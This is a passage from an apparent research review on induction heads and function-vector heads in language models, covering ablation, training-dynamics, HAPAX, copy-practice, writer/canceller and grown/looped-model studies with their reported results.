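Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. In all of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the answer is one of a few labels, and the examples usually contain it. A head can therefore help by attending to the right label and copying it, as in the circuit that Gao and Gao traced, but copying would not work for antonyms. Ablation with exclusion on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks would show whether induction heads matter there in their own right or because some of them are also function-vector heads.

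The results on letter patterns are not entirely consistent either. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing three top induction heads from Llama 3.1 8B improved performance on repetition, recursion and centre-embedding. The researchers removed fewer heads than Crosbie and Shutova and set those heads' attention weights to zero instead of averaging their outputs, and either difference could have affected the result.

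### How the heads change during training

In multi-layer models of any size, induction heads form very early in training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes this as established but says it is less clear when and why they form in training on natural language.

Yin and Steinhardt tracked both kinds of head through the training of seven Pythia models, using eight checkpoints (copies saved during training) of each. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off or declining slightly. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. These times are approximate because there were so few checkpoints.

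Many of the heads that ended up among the top function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training. Their induction scores later fell as their function-vector scores rose. The reverse change was never observed, and heads that ended up as induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout training.

They offer two explanations, which they call conjectures. The first is that induction is an early stage of the function-vector mechanism, which later replaces induction because it works better. This fits the order in which the heads appear, but some function-vector heads had low induction scores at every checkpoint, so not every such head goes through an induction stage.

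The second conjecture is that these heads continue to do induction and gain another function. Their more varied attention would then lower their induction scores, even if they could still match and copy. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still harms in-context learning a lot. But that argument concerns function-vector heads that are not good at induction, and doesn't show what happened inside the heads that changed.

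Few-shot accuracy started to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads became prominent. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads cause the initial improvement and function-vector heads cause the later one. Induction scores, function-vector scores and accuracy all change during ordinary training, so observing them together can't establish that the heads cause either improvement.

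### Training a model to copy less

Şahin and colleagues tested the link by changing the training itself. They trained a model with a billion parameters that got no credit for predicting tokens that an induction head could copy. A token at position j did not count towards the loss if the same pair had occurred before:

(x_{i−1}, x_i) = (x_{j−1}, x_j) for some earlier position i

In "fox nine rope fox nine", the second "nine" doesn't count because "fox nine" has already occurred, but the second "fox" does because "rope fox" is new. The method is called HAPAX, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

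By the end of training, the HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at continuing repeated random sequences. It also had fewer and weaker induction heads. To check whether training on fewer tokens could explain these differences, the researchers trained another model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens. After 5,000 steps, this model continued 93.5% of the random sequences correctly, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

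They then tested both models on 34 tasks that require generating an answer rather than extracting it from the query, such as naming a country's capital. Each prompt contained five examples. In some tasks, several queries share an answer, so the right answer can appear among the examples by chance. The researchers also ran a version in which no example had the same answer as the query.

| Test | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
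|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks, usual examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34 tasks, no example with the same answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Three sentence tasks, usual examples | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Three sentence tasks, no example with the same answer | 4.7% | 18.1% |

The sentence tasks show how much copying can affect a few-shot score. The ordinary model did far better than the HAPAX model when the right answer could appear among the examples, but worse when the answer could not appear there. In that second case, the two models began to improve at about the same time. The HAPAX model still formed function-vector heads and depended on them for these tasks.

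This is evidence against the idea that a model must go through the usual sudden rise of induction heads before function-vector heads can form. It doesn't show that function-vector heads can form without any induction, because the HAPAX model could still copy to some extent. The main results also come from one training run per method. Both runs ended at step 19,900, not long after Yin and Steinhardt first saw function-vector heads in Pythia, so the experiment covers only the early development of these heads.

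Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite approach. They trained models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with short sequences of random tokens, each followed by an exact copy. These sequences were common early in training and rarer later. They trained all models of the same size with the same amount of computation.

The extra practice made induction heads more active but didn't consistently improve few-shot accuracy. Among the largest models, the one trained only on natural text did best on a set of tasks from Todd and colleagues. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer did more harm than removing random heads, and the relative loss was greatest in the models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz infer that practice at copying spreads induction across more heads, making each one less necessary.

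Their ablation result seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's, but their result comes from comparing induction heads with random heads, so some of the harm they measured may come from ablating heads that also carry function vectors. Many of the tasks also involve selecting or changing an item in the query, and copying is more useful for that than for antonyms.

### Writers and cancellers

Removing a group of heads measures only their combined effect. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that heads that respond to the examples can work against one another. Some ("writers") support the right answer, while others ("cancellers") suppress it.

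He tested Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, labelled A or B by a hidden rule, and then a fifth pair for the model to label. In the hierarchical task, the rule might be that a pair is A if its sum is greater than 7. In the modular task, the label depended on whether the sum was divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

The strength of the model's preference for the right label is

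R = log P(right label) − log P(other label)

To classify the heads, Wang first selected those whose direct contribution to R depended on the example labels, along with others whose contribution was large. He then used pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules. For each head, he restored only its direct contribution from the clean prompt and calculated

effect = average of (R with the head restored − R corrupted) / (R clean − R corrupted)

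Suppose changing the rule lowers R by 2 and restoring one head raises it by 0.2. The head's effect is then 0.2/2 = 0.10, or a tenth of the change. Heads that passed a significance test counted as writers if their effect was at least 0.05 and as cancellers if it was −0.05 or lower.

Wang then set each group's outputs to zero on 500 new prompts. The table shows how R changed and how removing cancellers affected accuracy.

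| Task and model | R without writers | R without cancellers | R without both | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
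| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in every case, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the first row, the effects of the two groups almost exactly offset each other. A researcher who removed both at once would see no average change in R and might conclude that none of these heads mattered.

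The effect on accuracy was less consistent when Wang replaced the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros. Removing cancellers then changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +7.4 points. Removing writers raised accuracy in all three models on the modular task, although it still lowered the average of R. This can happen if R falls a lot on a few prompts and rises on many others just enough to make the answer correct.

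Cancellers attended less to the example labels than writers did and more to the commas and spaces, but most cancellers' suppression still came mainly from the examples and the query. For the strongest canceller in each of the six cases, Wang kept the attention weights fixed and shuffled which position supplied which value. This removed 52% to 83% of the head's negative contribution, so these heads suppress the right answer because of what they read at particular positions.

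The same heads can play the opposite role in another task. When Wang removed the hierarchical task's six cancellers from the smallest model as it processed antonym prompts, the logit for the right antonym dropped by 1.56, so this group had been supporting the correct answer. When the model had to name a country's capital, removing the group raised the right answer's logit, as it had with the number rules. Removing the modular task's cancellers had no clear effect on antonyms.

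Cancellers may not be function-vector heads in Todd and colleagues' sense. Their selection method favours heads that support right answers, so it would tend to exclude heads that suppress them. Wang used a different method and didn't compare the two sets of heads. His main tests also had only two possible answers, and the models got only 55% to 61% right before he removed anything. Cancellers might matter less in a model that has learned the task well.

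### Grown and looped models

Kapl and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, repeated ablation with exclusion on models that reuse their layers. A grown model starts with few layers and gets deeper during training by copying some of them. For example, a model with layers numbered 0 to 7 becomes

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7

where the repeated numbers are copies, which can then change independently. A looped model instead passes the residual stream through the same layers more than once, and these layers always share their weights.

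The main comparison was between an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters and 36 layers, a grown model that started with 4 layers and reached the same size, and a looped model that used 8 of its 28 layers twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

Copying layers to grow the model also copied its induction heads. The grown model's twelve strongest induction heads came from four heads in the original 4-layer model. Ten of the twelve came from two heads that were already strong at induction before the first copying step. Function-vector heads also recurred across the copied layers, but they emerged later.

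Kapl and colleagues measured few-shot performance on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In all three models, removing function-vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads, which agrees with Yin and Steinhardt. However, removing a larger share of the induction heads reduced accuracy more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Training a model to reuse layers therefore seems to make it rely more on induction heads, even for few-shot tasks.

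The researchers also measured how much the loss increased at each position in ordinary text when they removed 9% of the heads. The increase from removing function-vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing. Induction heads eventually became more important for predicting later tokens in the grown and looped models, but function-vector heads remained more important in the ordinary model.

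The token-loss difference can also show little change when the model has become worse at predicting both the 50th and 500th tokens. If removing function-vector heads raises both losses by about the same amount, the increases cancel when one loss is subtracted from the other.

Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each type at each size, so some of the differences between types could be due to chance. The three types' reliance on function-vector heads also varied with model size.
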